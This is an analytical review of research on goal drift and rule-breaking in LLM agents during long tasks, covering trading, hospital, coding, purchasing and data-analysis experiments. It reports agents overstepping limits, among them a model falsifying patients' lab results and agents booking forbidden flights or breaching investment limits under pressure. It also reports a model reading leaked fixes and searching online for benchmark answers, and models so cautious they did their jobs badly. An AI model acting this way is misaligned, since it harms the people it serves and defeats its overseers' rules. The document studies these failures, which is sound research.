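In a harder version, GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters pursuing a temporary goal of low emissions, then ten more in which it should have pursued profit instead. Of the models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its score back to zero within ten quarters. When the temporary phase lasted 16 quarters, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking also did so.

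Much of the inherited drift in the 32-quarter version came from old holdings. The newer models consistently put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental ones. The score covers the whole portfolio, so it can then stay high for a long time. Suppose an agent inherits $200 million in the wrong stocks and receives $10 million a quarter. If it invests all the new money correctly for ten quarters but sells nothing, $200 million of its $300 million is still in the wrong stocks, for a score of 0.67 (ignoring growth). The agent has broken an instruction by not selling, but it hasn't adopted GPT-4o mini's goal.

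*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) observes that earlier research on agents' histories did not separate the written record from the state of the world. These takeovers have the same problem, because the new agent inherits both a transcript of drift and the resulting portfolio. Researchers could separate the two by giving one agent the transcript with a corrected portfolio and another the drifted portfolio with an empty transcript.

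A borrowed record may also affect an agent less than its own record would. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that frontier models sometimes recognise that they didn't write their earlier turns, and sometimes return to their usual behaviour without mentioning it.

The trading results come from ten seeds per condition, and the pressure takeover uses a single GPT-4o mini transcript. Even if a model recovers in all ten runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

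A larger set of models shows similarly wide differences between families. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which three harmful actions had already taken place, then offered two safe and two harmful next steps. With a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 48% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76%. Gemini's rate fell to 47% when the options were reordered, so its original rate was partly due to their order. The neutral prompt was also not tested with a record of harmless actions, so some of these choices may reflect a general willingness to cause harm rather than the influence of the record.

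### Reversed goals, user instructions and a hospital queue

Menon and colleagues designed their goal-reversal test because they suspected that models might follow their own records especially closely. They switched the goal from profit to low emissions by editing the system prompt, without telling the agent. The agent's record was one obstacle to switching, and the messages in the second phase, which also encouraged profit, were another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept seeking profit. With thinking, it switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

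The researchers also tested whether resistance to drift comes from ranking the system prompt above a user's messages. They set profit as the system goal, immediately added a user message demanding low emissions, and counted how often the agent still pursued profit over ten quarters. If this ranking were the main defence against drift, the models that obeyed the system prompt most reliably should also have resisted the influence of GPT-4o mini's record.

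| Model | After 30 quarters of GPT-4o mini's drift | After the goal reversal | When a user set the opposite goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the system goal | Switched | Kept the system goal in every run |
| Qwen3-235B | Took on the drift | Did not switch | Kept the system goal more often than any model except the two GPT models |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Took on the drift | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
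| Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | Identified the goal but struggled to carry it out | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | Identified the goal but struggled to carry it out | Switched | Kept the system goal more often than without thinking |

Qwen3-235B obeyed the system prompt fairly well in the direct conflict but was among the models most vulnerable to an inherited record. There are too few models to rule out a moderate link between obedience and resistance to drift, but a short obedience test is clearly a poor substitute for a drift test. Gemini 2.5 Flash also doesn't fit well with the suspicion about models' own records, because it adopted another model's drift but abandoned its own profit-seeking as soon as the prompt changed. The two tests differ in their goals and length, so the comparison is rough.

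In the simulated emergency room, where the agent must put insured patients first, inherited records had less effect. When given the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted under pressure, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. When given the record of a goal-switching run, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking failed to recover fully. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking drifted under ordinary pressure even without an inherited record.

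Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and that differences in length or in the models' values may matter too. Past mistakes in the hospital task may also disappear on their own, because patients leave the queue, whereas a stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. These experiments used only five seeds, and five recoveries out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

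### How copying affects the direction of drift

A simple calculation shows how a model can resist pressure almost perfectly and still inherit drift. Suppose an agent copies a randomly chosen earlier decision 80% of the time, and otherwise decides afresh and never breaks its rule. If it starts with an empty record, it never breaks the rule. If it takes over a record of 30 violations, it has an 80% chance of breaking the rule on its first decision and about a 76% chance on its tenth.

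Copying past actions in proportion to how often they appear in the record doesn't by itself raise the violation rate. If the agent breaks the rule 10% of the time when it decides without copying, its expected violation rate stays at 10% however long it works. The rate grows only if something else shifts the record towards violations, or if the agent copies the more common behaviour more than proportionally, for example by choosing an action 80% of the time when it makes up 60% of the record. Agents in the goal-reversal test almost always followed one goal or the other completely. Strong copying of the more common behaviour would produce this pattern, but so could a single decision at the start of the second phase.

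Copying earlier actions can also make an agent more cautious. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 small models that decide whether to carry out requests such as deleting files. In one scenario, an agent correctly deletes a file after its legal hold has ended, then reaches another file whose hold is still active. The earlier correct deletion made violations more common in all 13 models, and in the worst case the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. When the researchers edited the history so that the agent had skipped the earlier file, most of the affected models they tested became more likely to skip the restricted one.

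Most of the models the researchers questioned judged the restricted item to be allowed. They had carried over an earlier judgement rather than knowingly broken a rule. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect. An invoice agent could make the same mistake even if all its past payments were correct, by paying a suspended supplier after correctly paying one whose suspension had ended.

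Copying could lead the invoice agent to keep skipping look-ups or to keep making unnecessary double checks. It could therefore sustain drift toward efficiency, but something else would have to start that drift, such as training for brevity or notes that praise fast sessions. Chance lapses could also start it, though they would make some agents hastier and others too careful.

### Unsold stocks and saved effort

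Of the results in these experiments, the failure to sell looks most like effort saving, because the agent needs a separate tool call for each stock it sells and does less work if it leaves its old holdings alone. But the agents whose context the researchers emptied did not become worse at selling after longer profit phases, even though they had the same stocks to sell, so avoiding work does not fully explain the failure. An agent might save more effort as its context fills, but a block of filler had little effect on most models, with Haiku's failure to sell as the exception.

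Unclear instructions explain only some of the unsold stocks. When Menon and colleagues told agents explicitly that their budget included existing investments, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently after taking over GPT-4o mini's record, where before it had followed it imperfectly. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. Some agents may also have been waiting for permission to sell. In one run, Qwen3-235B identified two slow-growing holdings as "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell.

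The agent may instead be copying its own past actions, so that after dozens of quarters of buying stocks it simply goes on buying. To distinguish this from effort saving, researchers could have an agent trade heavily for 32 quarters, then instruct it to leave its portfolio alone. An agent that tends to save effort should follow this instruction easily, while one that copies its past actions should keep trading.

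## Experiments that set efficiency against safety rules

The trading experiments did not test efficiency directly, but Saebo and colleagues did, using programming tasks in which the agent's standing rule favoured either efficiency or security. One of their three models drifted a long way under pressure, but toward security. In other experiments, agents have broken safety rules to finish a job or make it cheaper, often when following the rules would have meant missing a target.

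### Three pairs of opposing rules

Saebo and colleagues used OpenCode, an open-source programming agent whose harness reads a project's standing instructions from a file and adds them to the system prompt. In this file, they put one of two opposing rules for the agent to follow in all the code it wrote. Each pair of rules had its own small codebase.

| Pair | One rule | The opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
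| Efficiency and security | Rely on the stored result of an earlier authentication check | Recheck authentication before every sensitive operation |
| Convenience and security | Write the passwords of test accounts into the code | Keep those passwords out of the code |
| Utility and privacy | Send user records to the analytics system in full | Anonymise the records first |

Each run consisted of 12 requests for new features, in random order, and the agent could complete all of them under either rule. In half of the conditions, the code contained comments against the agent's rule. Some appeared next to important functions and others at the top of the file the agent was about to edit. Their tone ranged from a colleague's friendly suggestion to a formal legal notice. Each pair of opposing rules had four conditions (either rule, with or without these comments), with ten runs per condition. The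 models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, all from 2025.

### Drift toward security

GPT-5 mini, when given the efficiency rule and comments that favoured security, followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by step 9. It did not drift comparably when given the security rule and comments that favoured speed. Saebo and colleagues call this pattern asymmetric drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 seldom broke either rule, except for one Grok run that broke its rule at every step.

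If violations of the efficiency rule rise from 0% to 100% while violations of the security rule stay near zero, the reversed-instruction calculation gives a pull of 50 points toward security. Ten runs are enough to establish an effect this large, because if the true violation rate at step 9 were 74%, violations would occur in all ten runs only about one time in 20. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because an agent can break the efficiency rule only by writing a forbidden call, not by leaving something out.

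The other pairs mostly showed drift in the same direction. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved from convenience toward security and from utility toward privacy. GPT-5 mini broke the utility rule almost every time under pressure and never without it.

The main exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which moved from privacy toward utility. When comments argued for keeping the data complete, it sent out user records without anonymising them and told the user it had done so. Saebo and colleagues suggest this model may have had weaker safety training than the other two.

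GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 also broke the convenience rule more often as the run went on, even without pressure. The second model, which looked for planned violations, did not confirm this trend, and mistakes are a plausible cause because of how the experiment scores this pair. The convenience rule requires the agent to add a block of passwords to each file, so an agent that forgets the rule gets the same score as one that prefers security. The opposite rule forbids the passwords, so a forgetful agent would usually follow it by accident. An agent that left out the passwords to save typing would also seem to be drifting toward security.

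### Other explanations for the asymmetry

The comments for security may have been more persuasive than those for speed. An argument for security can mention data breaches and fines, whereas a sample comment for speed mentions a delay of about 150 milliseconds. GPT-5 mini's drift could therefore partly reflect stronger arguments rather than a stronger preference. The agent also read more comments as each run went on, so the rising curve may reflect accumulated persuasion rather than accumulated work. Showing the agent all the comments at the first step would help separate these two effects.

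The examples in the system prompt may also have influenced the agents. The security and efficiency versions had 12 examples each of the authentication call, presented as code to write in the security version and as code to avoid in the efficiency version. An agent that copied whatever it saw would tend to recheck authentication under both rules. But both versions of the convenience prompt contained many passwords written into code, and agents still moved away from writing them, so copying from the prompt is unlikely to be the main cause.

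The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. Saebo and colleagues found the text search more reliable than the model judge, which was inconsistent at recognising intent. But one sample comment in favour of speed contains the same authentication call that the search uses to identify compliance. A search of the whole file would have counted that comment as compliance, hiding violations of the security rule. According to the paper, the search covered only the code the agent wrote, which would avoid the problem. Both methods show the most important result, that GPT-5 mini's planned violations of the efficiency rule rose from 0% to 100% by step 9.

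A larger limitation is that the study covers only safety-related values, in small codebases with somewhat artificial rules. It can't show, for instance, how an agent would choose between speed and readable code. It also covers only product efficiency, not effort saving, so GPT-5 mini could prefer secure code and still skip its own checks to finish sooner.

The results also do not show that coding agents generally favour security. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, pairs of identical programming tasks in real C and C++ projects. The only difference within a pair was whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. Telling the agents to be careful about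 security reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Nobody had argued against security in these projects, so the agents seem to have followed the example of the existing code. GPT-5 mini may have moved toward security in the payment service largely because the comments mentioned it.

Too much caution can also be a failure. In *ManagerBench* (2025), most models either pursued their goals in ways that harmed people or became so cautious that they did their jobs badly. Some refused to damage objects even when no person would be hurt.

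### Breaking safety rules to finish a task

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) report drift in the opposite direction. They adapted 1,000 tasks from three agent benchmarks and a set of medical scenarios, adding strict rules that conflicted with what the user wanted. In one task, the agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane, but the fastest train arrives five hours late. Some tasks were impossible to complete within the rules, and the right response to those was to refuse and explain why.

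The researchers ran the tasks under low and high pressure, which they created with urgent requests and obstacles such as failing tools. They measured the average share of rules the agent followed at each step and the share of tasks it completed successfully.

| Model | Rules followed, low to high pressure | Success rate, low to high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 to 0.545 | 0.609 to 0.690 |
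| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 to 0.468 | 0.663 to 0.585 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.431 to 0.397 | 0.481 to 0.500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 to 0.328 | 0.122 to 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 to 0.322 | 0.131 to 0.092 |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents sacrificed safety to get the task done, but only GPT-4o's figures clearly fit this account. Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Qwen models also did worse at the tasks themselves. Llama's gain of 0.019 in task success is smaller than its standard error would be with 1,000 independent tasks at each level of pressure.

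The success rate is also a poor test of this explanation. On an impossible task, a justified refusal counts as a success, so an agent can't raise its score by booking a forbidden flight instead of refusing. GPT-4o's additional successes must have come from runs that would otherwise have ended without a completed task or a justified refusal.

The agents' written reasoning gives better evidence of a trade-off. A GPT-4o judge scored it from 0 for a principled refusal to 5 for an explicit argument that the goal justified breaking the rule. Among the agents, GPT-4o averaged 4.6 and Qwen3-8B averaged 1.6. A score of 2 means the agent broke a rule through confusion, so Qwen3-8B's failures look more like limited ability than a deliberate trade-off. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 92.3% of a sample of 300 runs, which makes these scores reasonably credible.

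In the Tokyo example, the agent checked all the trains, tried again, and then booked a flight as an exception because the trip was urgent. It broke the rule only after a long search for a way to follow it, so it was trying to complete the task rather than save effort. Giving up might have taken less work.

The main experiment also compares agents' behaviour at different levels of pressure rather than at different times, so it does not measure drift. A preliminary study extended travel-planning runs to more than 50 steps, and agents then satisfied fewer of their constraints. A general decline in reliability could explain that result just as well as a growing tendency to prioritise finishing the task.

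### Do impossible tasks explain the difference?

The coding agents could finish their work under either rule, while many of the agents in Jiang and Tang's experiments could not. This seems a promising explanation for the opposite results, and a later theoretical paper helps to make it precise. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, suppose that an agent chooses the plan with the lowest value of

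pressure × chance of failure + penalty if the plan breaks a rule

Pressure is the work still required divided by the resources left, scaled up if the user is insistent. An agent should then break a rule when

pressure × (chance that the compliant plan fails − chance that the other plan fails) > penalty

If the compliant plan is certain to fail and the plan that breaks the rule is certain to succeed, the agent breaks the rule as soon as pressure exceeds the penalty. If the compliant plan has a 30% chance of failing and the other has a 10% chance, pressure has to exceed five times the penalty. In the coding experiments, the difference in the chance of failure was about zero, so the formula predicts no violations at any level of pressure. That fits the lack of drift toward efficiency, but it doesn't explain GPT-5 mini's drift toward security, which didn't help it finish. Jiang and colleagues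 describe their equations as conceptual abstractions, and their experiments don't measure the quantities in the formula.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) provides the best test of the explanation. Agents held business roles for 30 periods, with memory carried from one period to the next. In the main condition, the performance target became harder every ten periods. A control group did the same work with the original target throughout.

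In one role, agents managed a portfolio with a legal limit on how much they could put into a risky asset. All eight models stayed within the limit during the first ten periods. The target then rose above what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. It was 84.0% in the last ten periods. The control group had no violations.

Since only the target differed, this is strong evidence that an unreachable target can cause violations. In the control group, 30 periods of work with memory did not lead agents to break the limit to meet their original target, which is also useful evidence about drift. The violation rate leaves out decisions in which the agent took no action, so it may overstate how often agents broke the limit. The change in behavior was also sudden, as expected when the target changes on a particular date.

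The effect of an unreachable target varied by rule. In a second role, agents set wages, and during the last ten periods their target was 2,200 yuan when the legal minimum was 2,320. Five of the eight models paid less than the minimum in some decisions, but GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. In the first role, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had broken the investment limit in at least 90% of decisions once the target rose. These two models may place more weight on a worker's legal wage than on a limit on trades, which would fit Saebo and colleagues' suggestion that models hold some values more strongly than others.

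Agents can also break rules when a compliant option is available. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked purchasing agents to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. When the researchers stated in the system prompt that the law required a certified supplier, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the researchers added that there was a small fine and inspectors were unlikely to notice, Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34% of the time and Gemma 4 only 48%. Both models could still have bought from a certified supplier, so the extra cost was enough to change their choices.

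Of these results, this one comes closest to showing a pull toward product efficiency, but it isn't evidence of drift. The system prompt told the agents to be careful about cost, so they were weighing one instruction against another, and most conversations had only one turn. Urgent requests had an even larger effect in some conditions, reducing every model's compliance to 9% or less. However, the certified suppliers took at least a week to deliver while the others took two or three days, so a tight deadline might have ruled out every compliant option. The rule in those conditions was also vague. As quoted in the paper, it was only a statement that an environmental regulation covers such purchases.

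*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicted with legal, ethical or safety rules. In one scenario, an agent had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible. MiniMax M2.7 changed the laboratory results of the other 25 to make them eligible. Across all scenarios, Grok 4.20 committed serious violations in 62.8% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%, while Claude Opus 4.7 committed none in 80 runs. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that stronger models generally cheated more on programming tasks they could not pass honestly, but the Claude result suggests that stronger models don't inevitably cheat more.

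The wholesaler's invoice agent is in a similar position to the purchasing agents, because it can look up every supplier but doing so takes time. If a manager cut the deadline for the list from an hour to 40 minutes, the agent might have to skip some suppliers to finish on time. Its look-ups could then fall sharply on the day the deadline changed, while a copy with the old deadline kept checking every supplier.

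## Effort and rule-following during long tasks

Most of the agents that broke safety rules had a reason to, such as a target they could not reach. An agent might also change during a long task when nobody pushes it toward another goal, which is the invoice agent's ordinary situation. Some studies of long tasks measure ability, meaning whether the agent can still get the right answer late in a task. Others measure rule-following or effort. By its 40th supplier, the invoice agent might open the wrong register entry (ability), leave the register closed (rule-following), or look up the supplier without double-checking the result (effort). These failures can have different causes, and opening the wrong entry saves no work.

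### Fewer steps per request

The clearest decline in effort comes from data analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 tasks built from notebooks published on Kaggle, a data science website. In each task, an agent works through about 33 requests in one session, writing and running code in a notebook that keeps its variables from one request to the next. Many requests depend on much earlier ones. In an analysis of Netflix's markets, for example, the agent must return at request 24 to the scores it had at request 12, before it applied a penalty.

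On average, the five models in the study took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on. They averaged about 121 steps per task, or just under four per request, so early requests probably took more than twice as many steps as late ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents explore the data and build up code at first, then rely on what they have built and explore, check and refine less. Accuracy also fell, by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task.

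The falling accuracy may have causes other than the missing steps. Later requests tend to be harder. The models correctly answered 44% of requests that set up something new but only 22% of requests to return to an earlier version of the analysis. Many late answers were also wrong because the agent had made a mistake much earlier that was still in the notebook. Models that took more steps were not consistently more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 170 steps per task and scored 42%, while GPT-5.4 averaged 69 steps and scored 44%.

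We'd also expect steps to fall if an agent reuses its work, since it only has to load a file once. Xu and colleagues tested how much the accumulated work mattered by clearing GPT-5.4's notebook once partway through each task (at request 15 in a task of average length) while leaving the conversation intact. They then compared its accuracy on the remaining requests with its accuracy in an uninterrupted run. In tasks where the uninterrupted run got at least 70% of those requests right, clearing the notebook lowered accuracy substantially. In the other tasks, it raised accuracy slightly.

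The loss suggests that when a task was going well, the agent was reusing sound results, and many of the steps it had dropped were unnecessary. The gains fit the idea that in other tasks the agent had failed to recheck errors in its notebook. But chance could produce a similar pattern, because a task that scores unusually high or low in one run will tend to score closer to its average in the next, even if nobody clears the notebook.

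Other results from the study suggest that this effect is small. GPT-5.4's overall average had a standard deviation of 0.81 points across three complete runs. If the 68 tasks vary independently, this implies a standard deviation of about 7 points for a single task, while the differences between tasks were several times larger. Chance should then shift each group by only a few points, which might explain the slight gains but probably not the substantial loss. The evidence for reuse is therefore stronger than the evidence for neglect.

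No rule in these tasks requires an agent to recheck its earlier results, so taking fewer steps isn't a departure from its goal. A more direct test of neglect would be to plant a wrong value in the notebook early in some runs and late in others, then record how often the agent notices.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) found a drop in effort that reuse can't explain. The experiment removed the last 64 tokens of a model's almost finished reasoning and had the model write that part again with nothing added to its context, with 128 or 16,000 tokens of inserted text, or with a conversation of several turns. With any of the additions, the model was more likely to end its reasoning within those 64 tokens, and it used fewer words associated with doubt and self-checking. The reasoning before the cut was the same in every case, so having less left to do can't explain why the model stopped sooner.

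Even 128 tokens of inserted text had this effect, so the effect may depend partly on whether the context contains any other material, rather than on how long the agent has been working. An invoice agent affected this way might check less carefully from its second invoice onward, then start afresh the next morning.

### A rule that costs almost nothing to follow

McMillan's experiments tested whether Claude Code would follow an instruction to begin each function with a short comment. Compliance declined even though the rule took almost no effort to follow. The agent wrote 16,050 functions across 1,650 sessions. It never wrote the comment in sessions without the instruction, so its compliance in the other sessions was clearly a response to the rule.

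McMillan's odds ratio of 0.944 means that each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. If that rate were constant, an agent that started at 90% compliance (odds of 9) would, after 20 more functions, have odds of

9 × 0.944²⁰ ≈ 2.8

which corresponds to a compliance rate of about 74%. It's easy to misread the 5.6% as a fall in the compliance rate itself. That would give 0.9 × 0.944²⁰, or about 28%, and greatly exaggerate the decline.

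The actual decline was uneven, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. In files that define components, the building blocks of a user interface, compliance changed as follows:

| Task | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an analytics page | 98% | 66% | 14% |
| Reorganise a sidebar | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Add a login system | 90% | 55% | 84% |

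In the first two tasks, compliance stayed high throughout in the files that define whole pages and layouts. An agent that had completely lost the instruction should have stopped following it in those files too. The rule may instead have influenced some kinds of code less than others. Even in sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, 28% of functions lacked the comment.

Leaving out the comment saves only a few tokens in a function that may run to dozens of lines, so a desire to save effort is a poor explanation for the decline. Undirected decay or copying from earlier functions seems more likely. To rule out a pull toward efficiency, an experiment would need to reverse the rule, for example by banning the explanatory comments that agents write by habit. If agents are drifting toward efficiency, they should follow the ban more closely as the session goes on, whereas undirected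 decay should make the comments return.

McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs replication. The change was in the same direction in a second codebase and with a second model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each session had a single user request and no further messages from the user. Longer conversations, in which the harness may summarise or repeat the rule, could produce a different pattern.

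### Errors over many dependent steps

More steps can also reduce an agent's success without affecting its willingness to work. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on tasks where each step depends on earlier ones. The tasks are tracking several account balances through a series of transactions, following the value of a variable, making a sequence of edits to a short text, and using a tool to trace a hidden chain one link at a time. They mainly test ability, since they have no optional checks to skip.

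Mittal ran all the tasks except the hidden chain under three conditions, to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of a long context. The slope in the table is the change in the log odds of success each time the number of steps doubles, so a slope of −0.44 multiplies the odds by 0.64 with each doubling. The last column applies each slope to an agent that succeeds 90% of the time with two steps.

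| Condition | What the agent receives | Slope | Success with 32 steps, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 61% |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a carried-over state and only part of the history | −0.69 | 36% |
| Padded | All the operations in a single message | −0.40 | 65% |

The agents started from different success rates and did best in the natural condition at every length. Shortening the context made the decline steeper. Putting all the operations in one message lowered success but had little effect on how quickly it declined, so conversational back-and-forth does not seem to cause the decline. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters rather than the length of the context.

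This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the compressed condition shortens the agent's context but also removes some of its earlier work. Losing that work could do enough harm to hide any benefit from a shorter context. A cleaner test would keep the record intact and vary the amount of filler around it. In a similar test, Arike and colleagues replaced a trading agent's record with repeated tokens and found that length alone had little effect on most models. That result supports Mittal's view, though in a different task.

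In Mittal's longer runs, accuracy at each step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. Accumulated errors could explain this drop without drift, since one wrong account balance can make every later balance wrong even if the agent works just as carefully as before. The invoice agent's look-ups are mostly independent, so a mistake about one supplier shouldn't affect the next. Mittal's results therefore give little reason to expect the invoice agent to do worse by its 40th invoice.

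Success rates fell most in the task with the hidden chain. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. Most of the models are old or small, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The reported rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 15 runs.

Mittal's projections for longer tasks are less reliable than these measurements. Mittal projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks, based on an average reliability of 0.61 per step. But Mittal's own formula, which multiplies the reliability of the steps together, gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

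Models can retain simple facts for much longer. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation. Each later message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 right after 142 turns, when the researchers stopped, and the DeepSeek model did after 200.

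This is good evidence that a model can retain its opening instructions through a long conversation, but the test made remembering fairly easy. The models often restated the facts in their replies, so they could copy them from a recent message instead of retrieving them from the beginning. Ma and Liu also assumed that the DeepSeek model's context could hold the whole conversation. If it couldn't, the model may have depended entirely on its own replies for them.

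### Omissions in the first answer

Ma and Liu found far more omissions in single answers than in the long conversation. When they asked GPT-4o for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, it gave five. When they asked for a 1,000-word analysis, GPT-4o wrote 326 words and the DeepSeek model wrote 130. After they added an instruction to be as thorough as possible, GPT-4o wrote 988 words and the DeepSeek model wrote 712, so inability does not explain most of the shortfall. Ma and Liu suggest that training may have taught the models to prefer concise answers.

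These failures look more like effort saving than anything in the long conversation does, but they were there from the start, so they aren't drift. A researcher who tested a model only at the end of a long session could easily mistake such a habit for an effect of the session. The evidence for the habit is weak. Ma and Liu used three prompts, and when they asked for thoroughness they also increased the randomness of the model's output. In the list task, GPT-4o's answer was slightly shorter with the added instruction than without it.

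### Is impatience a kind of effort saving?

The marshmallow experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues lets agents finish early by taking one marshmallow instead of waiting 20 steps for two. Among the agents that waited at the first step, an average of only about 0.7% took the single marshmallow at each later step. Most models didn't become more likely to do this as they waited. The two exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, whose failures rose late in the wait.

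Taking the marshmallow early resembles effort saving in one respect, because it ends the run and spares the agent up to 19 further decisions. The reasons agents gave also suggest effort saving. Among agents that gave in during the first six steps, 43% mainly cited desire or temptation. In the last six steps, this fell to 16%, while 42% weighed drawbacks against benefits and 20% cited fatigue or boredom.

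Still, Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing the way people write about waiting, so a model that writes about being tired has not necessarily run out of anything. The agents were also playing roles. The odds of giving in at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult, and some agents had instructions to crave marshmallows. An agent playing a hungry child is arguably doing what its instructions imply when it eats the marshmallow.

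Waiting also requires no work, so an agent that gives up leaves no task unfinished. To test for effort saving, researchers could replace the waiting with 20 supplier look-ups. In one version, taking the smaller, earlier reward would let the agent skip the remaining look-ups. In the other, the agent would still have to complete them and write a report on each. An impatient agent would take the earlier reward in both versions, while an effort-saving agent would take it only in the first.

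### More effort brings more checking, but not always better results

Agents that check their work less don't necessarily do worse work. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the same tasks at different effort settings. The models generally checked their work more at higher settings. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, it averaged 6.6 checking actions at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. On those it failed at both settings, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The extra checks did not change the result in either group.

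Models often solved more tasks at higher effort settings, but not reliably. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol's setting from high to extra high, the model solved five command-line tasks that it had previously failed, but failed eight that it had previously solved. They ran each task only once per setting. Repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that chance can explain such reversals, so the result doesn't show that more effort hurts performance.

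An agent can also do more checks and still miss an important requirement. In one task, an agent running on GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. It passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it made more checks, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it needed to preserve.

Effort settings also change the kind of work an agent does. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that, at higher settings, agents can spend less of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already know and more on finding information, interpreting it, verifying it and recovering from problems. With reasoning switched on, agents did much less of the interpreting in their visible messages. Researchers who count only visible work could therefore mistake an operator's change of setting for a change in the agent's diligence.

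Turning reasoning off doesn't always save effort. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it needed an average of 21.5 calls to the model with reasoning off and only 5.4 at low effort. With reasoning off, it used no reasoning tokens but cost 4.6 times as much, because it had to reread its growing context so many times. Tracking only reasoning tokens would therefore suggest that the model was saving effort, even though it took more steps and cost more.

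Surprisingly, GPT-5.6-sol took shortcuts more often at higher effort. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, a repository's history could contain the official fix for the problem the agent had to solve. The agent read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. The agent still tried to find answers online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort. Its success rate at extra-high effort was 77.3% in the original version and 59.1% in the restricted one.

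The agent therefore took more shortcuts when it was working harder, perhaps because a longer search is more likely to turn up an existing answer. A shortcut can save effort, as when an invoice agent copies yesterday's approvals, but neither is evidence of the other. A drift score that counted every shortcut as saved effort would have ranked GPT-5.6-sol's settings in the wrong order.

### Changes in how a model describes itself

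Long sessions can also change how a model talks about itself. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from people using Claude Code and Codex. At various points, they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy. After hours of programming, a model that would normally deny having preferences might name Python as its favourite language.

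The researchers gave 23 models the record of one session with 1,242 user turns and compared their answers with their answers after filler text of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3, 17 of the models moved at least 0.3 points away from their usual assistant-like manner. The size of the shift depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed about whether the average shift was even away from that manner, and their combined estimate was only about 1% of the scale.

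The shift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and declined slightly after that. Summarising the context did not remove it. Shuffled or unrelated programming sessions had a similar effect, so the shift seems to come from reading real work of this kind rather than from the history of one particular session.

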